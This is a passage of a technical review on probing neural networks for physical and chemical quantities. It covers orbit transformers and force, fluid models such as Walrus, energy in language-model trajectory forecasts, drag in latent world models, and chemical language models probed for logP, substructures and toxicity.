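The two models differ in precision. An R² of 0.999 corresponds to a typical error of about 3% of the quantity's normal variation, and an R² of 0.9 to about 32%. Both models contain a fair amount of information about both descriptions. This is partly unavoidable, because a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse when the star's mass is fixed. In Liu and colleagues' units, half the ellipse's length is 1/(2/*r* − *v*²), where *v* is the planet's speed.

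The dispute also depends heavily on where each group sets its standard, because the two draw opposite conclusions from similar levels of decodability. Internò and colleagues treat a correlation of 0.91, which corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83, as evidence that their model had learned the physics. Liu and colleagues treat an R² of about 0.9 as a sign that theirs had not. The groups' data differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

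In a commentary on the work, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu argues that several world models can explain the same data equally well. Continuing an ellipse works for a single planet but fails for chaotic systems, where Newton's laws still apply. Training on more varied motion might therefore favour a model based on force. Varied motion would also make a better test, because continuing an ellipse and calculating forces would give different forecasts.

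### Calculating force from three positions

A linear probe can find force in a hidden state that contains only positions. Acceleration is the rate at which velocity changes, and three equally spaced positions are enough to estimate it:

acceleration ≈ (next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δ*t*²

Here Δ*t* is the time between positions. Force is mass times acceleration, so for a planet of known mass the same formula gives the force.

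In Liu and colleagues' units, with their time step of 0.2, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves 0.2 radians per step. Its true acceleration has a size of 1 and points towards the star at (0, 0).

| | *x* | *y* |
|---|---|---|
| Previous position | 0.9801 | −0.1987 |
| Current position | 1.0000 | 0 |
| Next position | 0.9801 | 0.1987 |
| Next − 2 × current + previous | −0.0399 | 0 |
| Divided by 0.2² | −0.997 | 0 |

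The estimate is within 0.4% of the true value. It is a weighted sum of three positions, with weights of 25, −50 and 25, and a linear probe can compute such a sum. If a hidden state holds the previous position, the current position and the model's forecast of the next one in linear form, a probe can learn these weights and read force almost perfectly. The model need not have calculated a force, because it could have found the next position by continuing an ellipse.

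Internò and colleagues' own mathematics points the same way. They derive an upper limit on the average squared error of the best linear probe for the change in a physical quantity over one step:

error ≤ *C*₁*ε* + *C*₂*K*²Var(*x*) + terms of order Δ*t*⁴

Here *ε* is the model's forecasting error, *K* measures how sharply the quantity curves as the state changes, Var(*x*) is the variance of the states, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are constants. If a quantity curves only gently, accurate forecasting alone guarantees that a linear probe can read its changes. Successfully probing such a quantity therefore adds little evidence beyond the accuracy of the forecasts. Gravitational force curves sharply near a star, so the guarantee is much weaker there.

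What force decoding proves depends on what else the model could have done. Liu and colleagues' two-position model had few options. Rearranging the formula gives

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δ*t*²

The first two terms are a weighted sum of the model's inputs, so only the acceleration term requires a nonlinear calculation. To forecast accurately, the model has to compute something very close to that term. This is a good reason to call the model Newtonian, but it follows from the design of the task, and the probe mostly confirms what the design already implies. The model may also have learned much less than Newton's law. Because the star's mass never changed, the model needed only a rule that gives one acceleration for each location.

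With 100 positions, the model can make its predictions in other ways, and a high score for force wouldn't show which one it used. The long-context model's lower score, an R² of 0.9, might mean that it doesn't calculate force, or only that no single hidden state stores three positions precisely enough. Precision matters because estimating acceleration from positions involves dividing by 0.2², which multiplies errors by 25, so a forecast that is off by 0.01 shifts the estimate by 0.25.

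In the models with bins, the three-position shortcut mostly fails on the raw data. Over a week, the sun's pull bends the Earth's path by about 0.0145 AU, roughly the width of one bin. Neptune's path bends about 900 times less, which is far too small to detect from three rounded positions. With six-month steps, the Earth covers half its orbit between observations, and the shortcut gives only about 40% of the true acceleration. A model has to combine many observations to do better. This counts in favour of Internò and colleagues' result, although their frozen model might be adding a more precise estimate of the planet's path to the rounded positions, rather than a force.

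A better baseline would give a linear probe the previous position, the current position and the model's forecast of the next one. If a probe on the hidden states did no better, the decoded force would add no information beyond those three positions. Researchers could also fit a probe for an invented force, such as one that falls with the cube of distance, much as Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of their robot's instructions. If the invented force were just as easy to decode, the hidden states would probably hold general information about position. If the real force were easier to decode, the probe might still be calculating it from the three positions.

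### Testing whether the model uses force

None of the three groups changed the force represented in a model to see whether its forecast changed, but researchers have done comparable experiments on other physical systems. *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024) studies transformers that predict the motion of a mass on a spring. It sets four criteria, two correlational and two causal, for concluding that a model uses a particular method. Predicting one of the method's intermediate quantities from hidden states meets only the first. By these criteria, the transformers used a known numerical technique, the matrix exponential, which multiplies the current position and velocity by a fixed table of numbers to get the next ones.

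*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) tested three video-generating models. The researchers fitted a probe for whether a ball rolls left or right. They then pushed the models' internal activity in the probe's "right" direction while the models generated videos in which the ball would otherwise have rolled left. In all three models, this made the ball roll right much more often than the control did.

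A researcher could increase the force represented in an orbit model by 10% and measure how the next forecast changes. In the circular example above, the forecast position should move towards the star by 0.1 × 1 × 0.2², or 0.004. The researcher would have to make the edit in a layer before the next position becomes decodable. In a later layer, the direction that represents force might overlap with the one that represents the forecast, so an edit could move the forecast position without affecting any calculation that depends on force.

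A follow-up to the dispute gives another reason to test force and forecasting separately. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of a similar orbit model and fine-tuned each to predict force, using 25 labelled points per orbit. They scored the predicted direction of the force with a cosine, which is 1 when the direction is correct, 0 when it is at right angles to the true force and −1 when it is opposite. The plain model averaged 0.337. A version that used positions relative to the star, with extra training on how its hidden states change over time, averaged 0.544.

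These scores are open to Internò and colleagues' objection, because Christou and colleagues updated the whole network. But all versions had the same fine-tuning, so the improvement suggests that scores on such tests do depend on what a model learned before fine-tuning. The force results come from one training run per version.

The version with the best force directions forecast positions less accurately than a version with a built-in component for the relative motion of pairs of bodies. Their mean squared errors were 0.14 and 0.063 AU², respectively. Training the plain model to output angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, cut its forecasting error from 1.08 to 0.14 AU², even though the model didn't use that output when forecasting. Learning about a physical quantity can therefore improve forecasts, but a model from which force is easier to learn isn't necessarily better at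 predicting positions.

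## Fluids, energy and drag: probing models of more complex physics

A few numbers describe a planet's motion, but simulating a star requires a pressure, density and velocity for each of hundreds of thousands of grid cells, and the results are less exact. Researchers who probe models of such systems usually look for a summary quantity, such as total energy, or a hidden property, such as drag. Their experiments show that a probe can succeed on a quantity the model received as input and fail on one that affects the model's forecasts.

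### Internal energy in three simulated gases

Internò and colleagues applied their frozen-probe method to networks that forecast three simulations: a turbulent layer of gas that cools by radiation, the outer envelope of a red supergiant star, and a supernova. They used the probe to predict, one step ahead, the gas's total internal energy, which is roughly the energy it holds as heat. The probe took the same weighted sum of the hidden state at every grid location and added up the results.

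The table shows results for the network with the best probe in each test, with the other methods' percentage errors for comparison.

| Simulation | Forecasting error | Correlation, frozen probe | Error, frozen probe | Error, linear probe on raw input | Error, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulent layer | 0.20 | 0.83 | 36.9% | 58.5% | 41.2% |
| Red supergiant | 0.02 | 0.91 | 18.2% | 88.2% | 21.1% |
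| Supernova | 0.36 | about 0.2 | 140.4% | 142.1% | 18.3% |

The success in the turbulent layer shows very little, because a weighted sum of the network's inputs can calculate the gas's total internal energy. The internal energy per unit of volume is *P*/(γ − 1), where *P* is the pressure and γ is a constant equal to 5/3, so it is 1.5 times the pressure. Pressure is one of the four quantities that the network receives for each cell. For example, if two cells of volume 1 have pressures of 2 and 4, their total energy is 1.5 × 6 = 9.

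The linear probe on the raw input should therefore have been almost perfect, apart from any change in energy during one time step. It did badly, probably because it had a separate weight for every number in the input. A 128 × 128 grid with four quantities per cell requires 65,536 weights, and there were only nine simulations to fit them on. The probe on the hidden states reused the same weights at every location, so it had far fewer. A matched baseline would apply the same weighted sum to the four raw quantities in every cell. Weights of 1.5 for pressure and zero for the other three would give nearly the right answer.

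Internò and colleagues also searched for a formula that fits the probe's output and found *E* ≈ 1.48*P*, which they describe as recovering the internal energy law. But they had trained the probe on labels equal to 1.5*P*, so the coefficient could come from the labels. The result shows that the network keeps information about pressure, which it needs anyway to forecast pressure.

For the red supergiant, the search returned *E* ≈ 1.45*P* + 0.42*ρv*², where *ρ* is density and *v* is the speed of the gas towards or away from the star's centre. Internò and colleagues call the second term a valid correction for kinetic energy because it has the right units. But their search penalised formulas with inconsistent units, so the units are no evidence that the term is right. Internal energy also excludes, by definition, the kinetic energy of the gas's bulk motion. The term could reflect motion that turns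 into heat by the next step, or it could be an error in the probe. Running the same search on the simulator's labels would help to decide, because if the term appeared there too, it would be a feature of the simulation.

They argue that energy becomes linearly decodable when a network forecasts well. The four networks they tested on the red supergiant only partly fit this claim. A standard U-Net, which compresses the grid and then expands it again, had a forecasting error of 0.09. Two Fourier networks, which process the grid as a set of waves, had lower errors of 0.05 and 0.04. Yet the probe's error was 25.6% on the U-Net and more than 90% on both Fourier networks. How well energy can be decoded evidently depends on the network's design or the choice of layer to probe, as well as on forecasting accuracy.

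### The supernova, where fine-tuning succeeds and the probe fails

In the supernova test, the frozen probe's average error was about 140% of the energy, and the correlation was about 0.2. Full fine-tuning cut the error to 18% and raised the correlation to 0.71. A researcher who used only fine-tuning might conclude that the network had already represented energy before it was fine-tuned.

Internò and colleagues argue instead that the network learned the task during fine-tuning. The intermediate results fit this explanation, because the error fell as more of the network could adapt to the labels, from 125.5% with a nonlinear probe on the frozen network to 65.0% with only the last layer fine-tuned. The 18.3% average also has a spread of 18.5 points, which suggests that the fine-tuned network still did badly in some of the 27 test environments.

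The failed probe doesn't prove that the original network had lost the information. The network's input included density, pressure and temperature in each cell, but the energy labels came from a lookup table instead of a simple multiple of pressure. A weighted sum could fail to match these labels even if the network copied its input perfectly. Poor forecasting doesn't fully explain the failure. In the turbulent layer, the two Fourier networks had forecasting errors of 0.49 and 0.58, higher than any network's in the supernova test, but probes on them still reached correlations of 0.61 and 0.67. The error scales may not be comparable between simulations, though.

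Fine-tuning a network with random weights on the same labels would be a useful control. If it also reached an error of about 18%, the original training would have contributed nothing. If it did much worse, the trained network must have contained something useful that the linear probe did not detect. The same control would help with the orbit dispute, where fine-tuning did worse than the frozen probe. Internò and colleagues attributed that result to damage to the network, but they attribute fine-tuning's better performance here to new learning. Both explanations are plausible, but someone who accepts both could dismiss any fine-tuning score, high or low.

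### Steering a fluid model

*Physics Steering* (Fear, McCabe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether changing a model's hidden states changes the physics in its forecasts. The model was Walrus, a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer that the research group Polymathic AI trained on 19 kinds of physical simulation. Most experiments involved shear flow, in which layers of fluid slide past each other and may roll up into vortices.

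To find a direction for vortices, they averaged Walrus's hidden states over simulations with vortices and over simulations of smooth flow, then subtracted one average from the other. They took the hidden states from the last layer before the part of the model that produces the forecast. During a new forecast, they added a multiple of this direction to the hidden states or subtracted it.

Subtracting the direction gradually removed two vortices from a forecast. That alone is weak evidence, because Walrus predicts changes from one step to the next, and an edit that merely set those changes to zero would also leave an initially smooth flow smooth. But adding the direction made vortices appear in a flow that would otherwise have stayed smooth, which setting the changes to zero can't explain.

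Fear and colleagues found a second direction by comparing simulations with the same viscosity but a 50-fold difference in how fast a tracer, similar to a dye, spreads. In the equations, the fluid carries the tracer along but the tracer does not affect the fluid's motion, so a correct edit would blur the tracer and leave the velocity and pressure unchanged. Adding the direction did blur the tracer, but it also smoothed the velocity and enlarged the areas of low pressure. The direction may represent smoothness in general, or other differences between the simulations used to find it.

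The vortex direction also affected other systems. In a simulated gas with shock waves, it produced more rotation, especially along the shocks, where vortices would be expected. In a simulation of two reacting chemicals, where fluid vortices don't exist, it turned moving spots into spirals. Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus may have an abstract representation of rotation.

The researchers acknowledge that they haven't settled whether the steered forecasts are physically realistic. When the direction kept its spatial pattern, subtracting it from a smooth shear flow inverted the pressure field, although reducing vorticity should flatten the field. Averaging the direction over space removed this problem but produced smaller vortices. Flows far from forming a vortex needed such strong steering that the velocity and pressure became badly distorted.

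Much of this evidence is images, but the equations of fluid motion allow a more exact test. A researcher could calculate how far each steered frame departs from these equations and compare that with the departure in an unsteered forecast. Pushing the hidden states equally far in random directions would show how much of the effect is specific to the vortex direction.

### Searching Walrus for enstrophy

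Researchers can also list many features of a model first and then look for physical quantities among them. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) did this in *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics* with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few features out of a large set. Their autoencoder expanded the 2,816 numbers at a middle layer of Walrus into 22,528 features, with 32 active at a time.

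They looked for enstrophy, a measure of the total rotation in a fluid, calculated by squaring the local rate of rotation and summing over the whole area. For one shear-flow simulation, they compared enstrophy at each time step with the total activity of each feature. The best-matching feature had a rank correlation of 0.85, meaning that ranking the time steps by its activity gave nearly the same order as ranking them by enstrophy.

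Rosenfeld and Sonnewald shuffled the enstrophy values 100 times to find out what chance alone would produce, and set a significance threshold of 0.30. About 10% of the features (roughly 2,250) passed, although a figure in the same paper gives 6%. They conclude that correlation with enstrophy isn't enough to identify the features that matter.

The threshold is probably too low. Enstrophy changes gradually over a simulation, and so may many features. Such quantities often correlate even when they are unrelated, but shuffling the time steps removes the gradual change and makes chance correlations look rarer than they are. Comparing each feature with the enstrophy of an unrelated simulation would be a harder test. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald also repeated the ranking, apparently with the rate of change of enstrophy, and the best feature reached only 0.50 against a threshold of 0.48, as we would expect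 if much of the original correlation came from shared trends.

Maps of where each feature was active also gave mixed results. Early in two different simulations, the same features were active in similar regions, such as the bands between layers of fluid, but the similarity faded as the flows developed. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald can't tell whether the features stopped tracking the flow or their method failed to follow a representation that had become more spread out.

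The labels may also differ from what Walrus represents. Its one-step forecasts look identical to the simulator's, but they have too little energy in medium-sized structures and too much in small ones. Enstrophy depends heavily on small structures, so the enstrophy of Walrus's forecast can differ from the simulator's value. A feature that tracked the forecast perfectly would then score lower for disagreeing with the simulator. Comparing the feature with the enstrophy of both the forecast and the simulation would separate the model's errors from the probe's.

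The two Walrus studies examined different layers. Fear and colleagues intervened on the model to change the amount of rotation, and Rosenfeld and Sonnewald tracked enstrophy, but neither study did both. Amplifying the feature that best tracks enstrophy and calculating the enstrophy of the resulting forecast would test whether Walrus uses that feature.

### Energy in language models that continue trajectories

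A general-purpose language model can also forecast simple physical systems from numbers in its prompt. *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning* (Song, Bae and colleagues, 2025) gave Alibaba's Qwen3-14B the positions of three masses joined by springs over 32 to 512 past time steps. The model then predicted the third mass's position for 32 more steps, with the other two positions supplied at each step. Its forecasts improved as the history got longer.

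The researchers correlated each of the 5,120 numbers in the hidden state with several forms of energy. Correlations with kinetic energy (the energy of motion) and potential energy (the energy stored in the springs) were highest in the middle layers and grew as the history got longer. They were also higher for successful forecasts than for failed ones, in which the predicted position barely changed.

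The correlations with total energy are less convincing because the prompt contains only rescaled positions, which aren't enough to determine total energy. For example, doubling every mass and the stiffness of every spring would double the energy but leave the motion the same.

Total energy also stays constant along each trajectory. Song and colleagues analysed 20 successful and 20 failed trajectories, so each group had only 20 different energies. If the 5,120 numbers were independent and varied only between trajectories, the best of them would reach a correlation of about 0.7 with energy by chance. The researchers compared energy with random values, which gave much weaker correlations. But if they drew a new random value at every time step, the best chance correlation would be only about 0.15. A fairer control would assign one constant random value to each trajectory.

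Kinetic and potential energy are better targets because they change over time. But they rise and fall with the oscillation, so a model that tracks only the stage of the cycle could produce similar correlations. A researcher could test for this by predicting energy from recent positions and speeds, then probing for the part of the energy that the prediction misses.

Song and colleagues also used gradients to estimate how strongly each part of the hidden state affects the predicted digits. In the middle layers, the parts that correlated more with energy tended to have more influence, but only in successful forecasts. There was little such pattern for position. This is some evidence that the model uses energy-related information, but it is weaker than evidence from editing the hidden state and measuring the new forecast, because gradients describe the effect of very small changes.

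### Drag that a probe misses

All the probes so far risk finding something that the model doesn't represent or use. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu et al., 2026) reports the opposite problem. It studies latent world models, which compress each video frame into a short vector and learn to predict future vectors instead of pixels. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) had already probed a model of this kind on video of an agent pushing a block. Linear probes recovered the block's position with a correlation of 0.986 and its angle with 0.902, both of which are visible in a single frame.

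Tan and colleagues chose properties that cannot be determined from a single frame. In their simulation, a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. Drag makes a gliding object's speed decay as *v*(*t*) = *v*(0)e^(−γ*t*), where γ is now the drag coefficient. Over the 0.8 seconds that the model forecasts, an object with γ = 0.5 travels a distance of 0.66*v*(0), while one with γ = 4 travels only 0.24*v*(0), so the correct forecast depends heavily on drag.

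The researchers first tested how well drag can be estimated from the model's inputs. They trained a separate network to do this, and it reached an R² of 0.41 on short clips in which the finger touches the object. A linear probe on the world model's hidden state reached only 0.12. From the probe result alone, one would conclude that the model had learned little about drag.

When an object was already gliding, the model's predicted distance fell as drag increased, at 1.04 times the true rate, although its predictions were generally too short. The weak probe result was therefore a false negative, at least about whether drag affects the forecasts.

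Part of the discrepancy comes from using different clips. Drag is hard to detect while a finger is pushing the object and easy to detect during a glide. On glides, a linear probe scored much higher than 0.12, but still well below the separate network's 0.99. The model might store the distance the object will travel, which combines speed and drag. Recovering drag from that distance would require correcting for speed, which a linear probe can't do because it only computes a weighted sum.

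A nonlinear probe could make this correction, but it scored only 0.05 on the contact clips. It should be able to do at least as well as a linear probe, so its lower score suggests that the training procedure didn't find the best fit. The result therefore doesn't rule out a nonlinear representation.

The model may also have no lasting estimate of drag and instead continue whatever slowing it has just seen. In another test, the finger pushed an object and then let go, so the model had seen little or no gliding. Its forecasts then hardly depended on drag, with a slope of about −0.03 times the true one. However, even a model that received the true drag value reached only 0.55 on this test, so part of the difficulty is in making the forecast.

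The properties a probe could read also depended on what the model had to predict. When a model received touch readings but predicted only future frame vectors, a probe for stiffness had an R² of about zero. The R² rose to 0.50 when the model also had to predict touch. Stiffness barely changes an object's motion, so encoding it does little to help a model that predicts only the scene.

Tan and colleagues found a similar effect in recordings of a real robot, where sensors supplied the labels. Linear probes recovered the current force with an R² of 0.91 from an untrained network that received force readings. The score fell below zero after the network was trained to predict only future frame vectors, but was 0.88 when training included force prediction. The high score therefore reflects information preserved from the input, much like the energy result in the turbulent layer. Recovering the force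 0.4 seconds ahead is a better test of learning, and the trained model scored 0.47 on it, compared with 0.38 for the untrained one.

Tan and colleagues also trained a model on an extra task, predicting how quickly gliding objects lose speed, and gave it each object's position and velocity. A linear probe could then read drag from the model almost perfectly during glides, but the model wrongly predicted that objects with more drag would travel farther. A researcher who compared only the probe scores would have chosen this model over the one whose forecasts responded to drag correctly.

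## Chemistry: from properties computed exactly to properties only measured

Chemistry offers exact, approximate and measured labels for the same molecules, so a researcher can fit several probes to the same hidden states and change only the source of the labels. The orbit and fluid experiments offered less choice of label source, because a single simulation usually supplied all the labels for a test.

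### Ethanol, from exact to measured

Chemists often write a molecule as a SMILES (Simplified Molecular Input Line Entry System) string, which lists the atoms along a path through the molecule. Ethanol is CCO, for two carbons and an oxygen. The notation leaves out most hydrogens. Parentheses mark side branches, matching digits mark the two atoms that close a ring, and lowercase letters mark atoms in aromatic rings such as benzene, c1ccccc1. The path can start at any atom, so OCC is also ethanol, and software usually picks one standard version, called the canonical string.

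A program can establish with certainty that ethanol has no rings. Ethanol's molecular weight is 46.07, the sum of the weights of its two carbon atoms (2 × 12.011), six hydrogen atoms (6 × 1.008) and one oxygen atom (15.999).

LogP is less certain. It is the base-10 logarithm of a molecule's concentration in octanol, an oily solvent, divided by its concentration in water when the two liquids are in contact. RDKit, the free chemistry program, estimates it with a formula that Scott Wildman and Gordon Crippen published in 1999. The formula sorts atoms into 68 types and adds up a fixed contribution for each atom:

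| Atoms in ethanol | Contribution to logP |
|---|---|
| Carbon at the end of the chain | 0.1441 |
| Carbon attached to the oxygen | −0.2035 |
| Oxygen | −0.2893 |
| Five hydrogens on the carbons | 5 × 0.1230 = 0.6150 |
| Hydrogen on the oxygen | −0.2677 |
| Total | −0.0014 |

A logP of −0.0014 means that ethanol would be almost equally concentrated in octanol and water. The measured value is about −0.31, which means it is about half as concentrated in octanol as in water. An error of this size is ordinary for this formula, since Wildman and Crippen fitted the contributions to measurements of about 9,900 molecules and the typical error on those molecules was about 0.7.

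Other approximations take far more computing time. Quantum-chemical programs estimate the energies of a molecule's electrons, and their estimates depend on which approximation the researcher picks. Docking programs try many positions of a molecule against a protein and score the best fit. No program predicts toxicity dependably. Researchers find the dose of ethanol that kills half of a group of rats by experiment. It is roughly 7 grams per kilogram of body weight, but the results differ between studies.

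### Substructures and the surface of the string

The most exact labels in chemistry record whether a molecule contains a particular group of atoms. Karnysheva, Klakow and Lee (2026), in *Probing Chemical Language Models*, tested probes for 78 such substructures on eight models trained to fill in hidden parts of SMILES strings from as many as 480 million molecules. For each layer, they fitted linear probes to the hidden state at a special token that stands for the whole molecule. They used three samples, each with 100,000 training molecules and 20,000 test molecules, and compared the results with those from networks of the same design with random weights.

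Training improved the average score in most of the models, particularly in the upper layers. The clearest gains were for carboxylic acids, phenols, amides and ketones. Training added little for rings, which probes already found very well in the first layer of untrained networks. Karnysheva and colleagues point out that canonical strings mark aromatic rings with lowercase letters. A probe for aromatic rings can therefore succeed by detecting lowercase letters, even though its labels are perfectly accurate.

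Some substructures became harder to decode after training. In all the models, scores fell for furan, thiophene and thiazole, three kinds of aromatic ring that contain oxygen or sulphur. Most models also lost information about halogens, such as chlorine, in their upper layers. The researchers suspect gaps in the training data. Another possible explanation is that training replaces some of the information about individual symbols with information about their surroundings. A lowercase *s* or *o* appears almost only in rings like these, and a halogen has its own symbol, so an untrained network can preserve the evidence for these substructures by passing the symbols along unchanged.

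The study covers only whether a substructure is present. Counting its occurrences or locating it in the molecule would be harder from a single telltale symbol.

### How size and string length inflate the scores

On a dataset of straight-chain alcohols, a probe could predict molecular weight and calculated logP perfectly even if it detected only the length of each molecule's string. Each carbon added to ethanol's chain adds one C to the string, 14.03 to the molecular weight and 0.39 to the calculated logP. Hexanol, CCCCCCO, has a weight of 102.18 and a calculated logP of 1.56.

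Real datasets are more varied but have the same problem. Elabid and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a molecule into a short vector and then rebuilds it, on about 794,000 molecules. They wrote the molecules in SELFIES, a notation in which any sequence of symbols stands for a valid molecule. String length had a rank correlation of 0.976 with the number of non-hydrogen atoms and 0.946 with molecular weight.

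They corrected for this by probing only for the part of each property that four statistics of the string can't predict: its length, its number of branch symbols, its number of ring symbols, and its entropy, which measures how evenly it uses different symbols. The table shows R² before and after this correction for the best of their three models.

| Property | Source of the label | Linear probe | Linear, corrected | Nonlinear probe | Nonlinear, corrected |
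|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy atoms | Exact count | 0.975 | 0.655 | 0.996 | 0.933 |
| Molecular weight | Exact sum | 0.948 | 0.592 | 0.990 | 0.938 |
| Rings | Exact count | 0.938 | 0.794 | 0.985 | 0.958 |
| Polar surface area | Sum of estimates for small fragments | 0.806 | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.916 |
| LogP | Empirical formula | 0.797 | 0.686 | 0.934 | 0.901 |
| Spiro atoms (atoms that join two rings at a single point) | Exact count | 0.088 | 0.073 | 0.628 | 0.608 |

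Before the correction, linear probes seem to recover most of the exact properties better than the estimated ones. After it, molecular weight, which is exact, scores lower than logP, which is estimated. The number of spiro atoms has by far the lowest scores, though it is as exact as the number of rings. How easily a linear probe recovers a property evidently depends more on how closely the property follows from features of the string than on whether its labels are exact.

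The corrected probe's errors are about the same size as the original probe's, but its score is lower because R² now compares them with a smaller amount of variation. The four statistics explain 36% of the variation in logP, and the corrected probe explains 68.6% of the remaining 64%, or about 44% of the original variation. Together they explain 80%, almost exactly what the original probe did. If the same holds for molecular weight, its two scores imply that the four statistics alone explain about 87% of the variation. An R² of 0.948 for molecular weight would then be only about 0.08 higher than the R² from those statistics alone.

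The correction doesn't cover every shortcut. RDKit's logP is a sum over atoms, so a probe could predict much of it from the numbers of carbons and oxygens, which the four statistics don't distinguish. Subtracting a prediction based on the number of each kind of atom would make the test stricter. Elabid and colleagues recommend that future work also control for the size of the molecule's graph, its scaffold and its functional groups.

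They also tested whether moving a molecule's vector along a probe's direction changes the molecule that the network rebuilds. They moved the vectors of 50 molecules step by step and computed the properties of the new molecules. LogP and polar surface area rose steadily along their own directions, while the number of rings changed less regularly. The decoder builds the molecule from this vector, so it necessarily uses the vector's contents. The experiment adds evidence that one direction has a similar chemical effect on many different molecules, though moving along it may also change other properties.

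### Descriptors and docking scores in one family of models

Balaji and colleagues' work allows a comparison between labels that are easy to obtain and ones that are hard to obtain. They trained NovoMolGen, a family of chemical language models with 500,000 to 1 billion parameters, and fitted linear probes for 36 properties. The probing set contained about 21,000 molecules, including known drugs and inhibitors, and the researchers had removed similar molecules from the models' training data.

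| Target | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the string is valid (accuracy) | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Physicochemical descriptors, such as weight and logP (R²) | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Docking scores (R²) | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Goals from a molecular design benchmark (R²) | 0.57 | 0.78 |

Probes predicted the descriptors better than the docking scores at both sizes, but this may not be because the descriptor labels are more accurate. A docking score depends on how a molecule fits a protein in three dimensions, and the string contains neither the protein nor the molecule's shape. Docking programs also search partly at random, so a second run can give a different score. Docking the same molecules twice would show how much of the variation is noise, and hence the highest R² that any probe could reach. The descriptor group mixes exact properties with estimates such as logP, and the reported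 average doesn't separate them.

Molecular size may also explain much of the success with docking. Larger molecules tend to get better docking scores because each extra atom can add contact with the protein. The smallest model's R² of 0.68 is consistent with this explanation, since a network with only 500,000 parameters is unlikely to represent how a molecule fits into a protein. Applying Elabid and colleagues' correction to these scores would test the explanation.

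Balaji and colleagues trained each probe on 80% of the molecules and tested it on the other 20%. Known inhibitors of a protein often come in families with the same core, so the scores may be too high if the split put members of the same family in both sets.

Probe scores also rose with model size, but the models' ability to design molecules improved little. After fine-tuning to find molecules with good docking scores, a model with 5 million parameters reached a total of −65.8 over five proteins, and the model with 1 billion parameters reached −66.2, where lower is better. On the design benchmark, the total rose only from 16.45 to 16.68. Either the larger models' extra information was of little use for these tasks, or fine-tuning could find good molecules without it.

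Many of the probed molecules are known inhibitors, so laboratories have measured how strongly they act on their target proteins. Researchers could fit probes to both these measurements and the docking scores, to compare measured labels with approximate ones on the same molecules.

### Measured properties and what the probe adds

In *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?*, Kenneth, Adams and colleagues (2026) worked directly with measured properties. They used sparse autoencoders, the method Rosenfeld and Sonnewald used on the fluid model Walrus, to study MolFormer, a model trained on SMILES strings. Each autoencoder turned the 768 numbers at one layer into 3,072 features, with 128 active at a time.

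The researchers then used the features in linear models for 21 tasks about how the body absorbs and processes drugs and how drugs harm it. They compared the features with MolFormer's original hidden states, with standard descriptors, and with fingerprints, which are lists of the small substructures in a molecule. The sparse features did best on 16 tasks, the original hidden states on four and the descriptors on one. These counts don't show the size of the margins, and the sparse features also gave the linear model four times as many inputs as the hidden states did.

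One task used results from the Ames test, in which researchers expose bacteria to a chemical and look for mutations. The feature with the most influence on the predictions was active on nitrogen atoms bonded to other nitrogens, as in nitrosamines. The next two were active on positively charged nitrogen, one in nitro groups and the other in azides. Chemists already associate all three groups with mutations.

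MolFormer was trained on molecular strings, with no test results, so these findings don't show that it believes the molecules cause mutations. Its features represent groups of nitrogen atoms. The linear probe learned from the Ames results that such groups often go with mutations, so most of the toxicological information is in the probe. Any probe fitted to measured labels could similarly combine exact structural facts from the model with a statistical rule from the labels, and score well on a property that the model doesn't represent.

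The explanations for the other tasks were less clear. For inhibition of CYP2C9, a liver enzyme that breaks down many drugs, only one of the three most influential features matched known chemistry. For lipophilicity, the tendency to dissolve in fats, none of the top features corresponded to a single specific concept, although one was active on aromatic carbons, which raise lipophilicity, and another on carboxylic acids, which lower it.

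Karnysheva and colleagues also used measured lipophilicity (4,200 molecules) and solubility (1,127 molecules), but they fine-tuned the whole model to predict them. The table gives the root mean squared error, a measure of typical error size, in logarithmic units.

| Method | Lipophilicity | Solubility |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the average | 1.013 | 2.057 |
| Best fingerprint method | 0.640 | 0.830 |
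| MolFormer design, random weights before fine-tuning | 0.832 | 0.808 |
| MolFormer, trained on strings before fine-tuning | 0.565 | 0.587 |

These errors correspond to an R² of roughly 0.69 on lipophilicity for the trained MolFormer and 0.33 for the version that started from random weights. On solubility, the figures are about 0.92 and 0.85. A high score on a measured property can therefore depend little on what the model learned beforehand. Solubility is easier to predict in this dataset partly because its values vary so widely.

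The researchers repeated the substructure probes after fine-tuning. Scores changed more for groups that chemists consider important for lipophilicity than for other groups, and probes for carboxylic acids mostly improved. This suggests that fine-tuning adjusted the relevant parts of the representation. To test whether the model uses the information about carboxylic acids, researchers could remove it from the hidden states and check whether predicted lipophilicity rises. In another experiment, extra training on molecules with poorly represented substructures made those substructures easier to decode but didn't reliably improve the lipophilicity predictions.

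### General language models that calculate better than their probes

Unlike MolFormer, a general language model is trained on chemistry textbooks and papers, so it could have learned measured properties as facts. In *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs*, Raja, Morris and Chai (2026) tested 16 language models on molecules written in nine notations, including SMILES, systematic chemical names and two formats that list every atom and bond. They asked for computable properties instead of measured ones such as solubility and toxicity, because measured properties are harder to infer from a structure and the usual datasets have probably leaked into the models' training data.

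They probed one of the models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, for molecular weight, logP and polar surface area, using 1,000 molecules and the hidden states at layer 24 of 36. The probes worked best on MolJSON, a format created after the model's release. MolJSON and CML are the two formats that list atoms and bonds, but the probes did worse on CML even though it contains much the same information.

When the model was prompted for logP and polar surface area, its answers tracked the computed values much more closely than the probes' predictions did. With canonical SMILES and the model's reasoning mode on, the rank correlation was 0.62 for logP and 0.64 for polar surface area. In most of the experiments on programs, by contrast, probes found answers that the models failed to give. Raja and colleagues suggest that the model works out these chemical properties while it writes, instead of storing them in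 a form that a linear probe can read.

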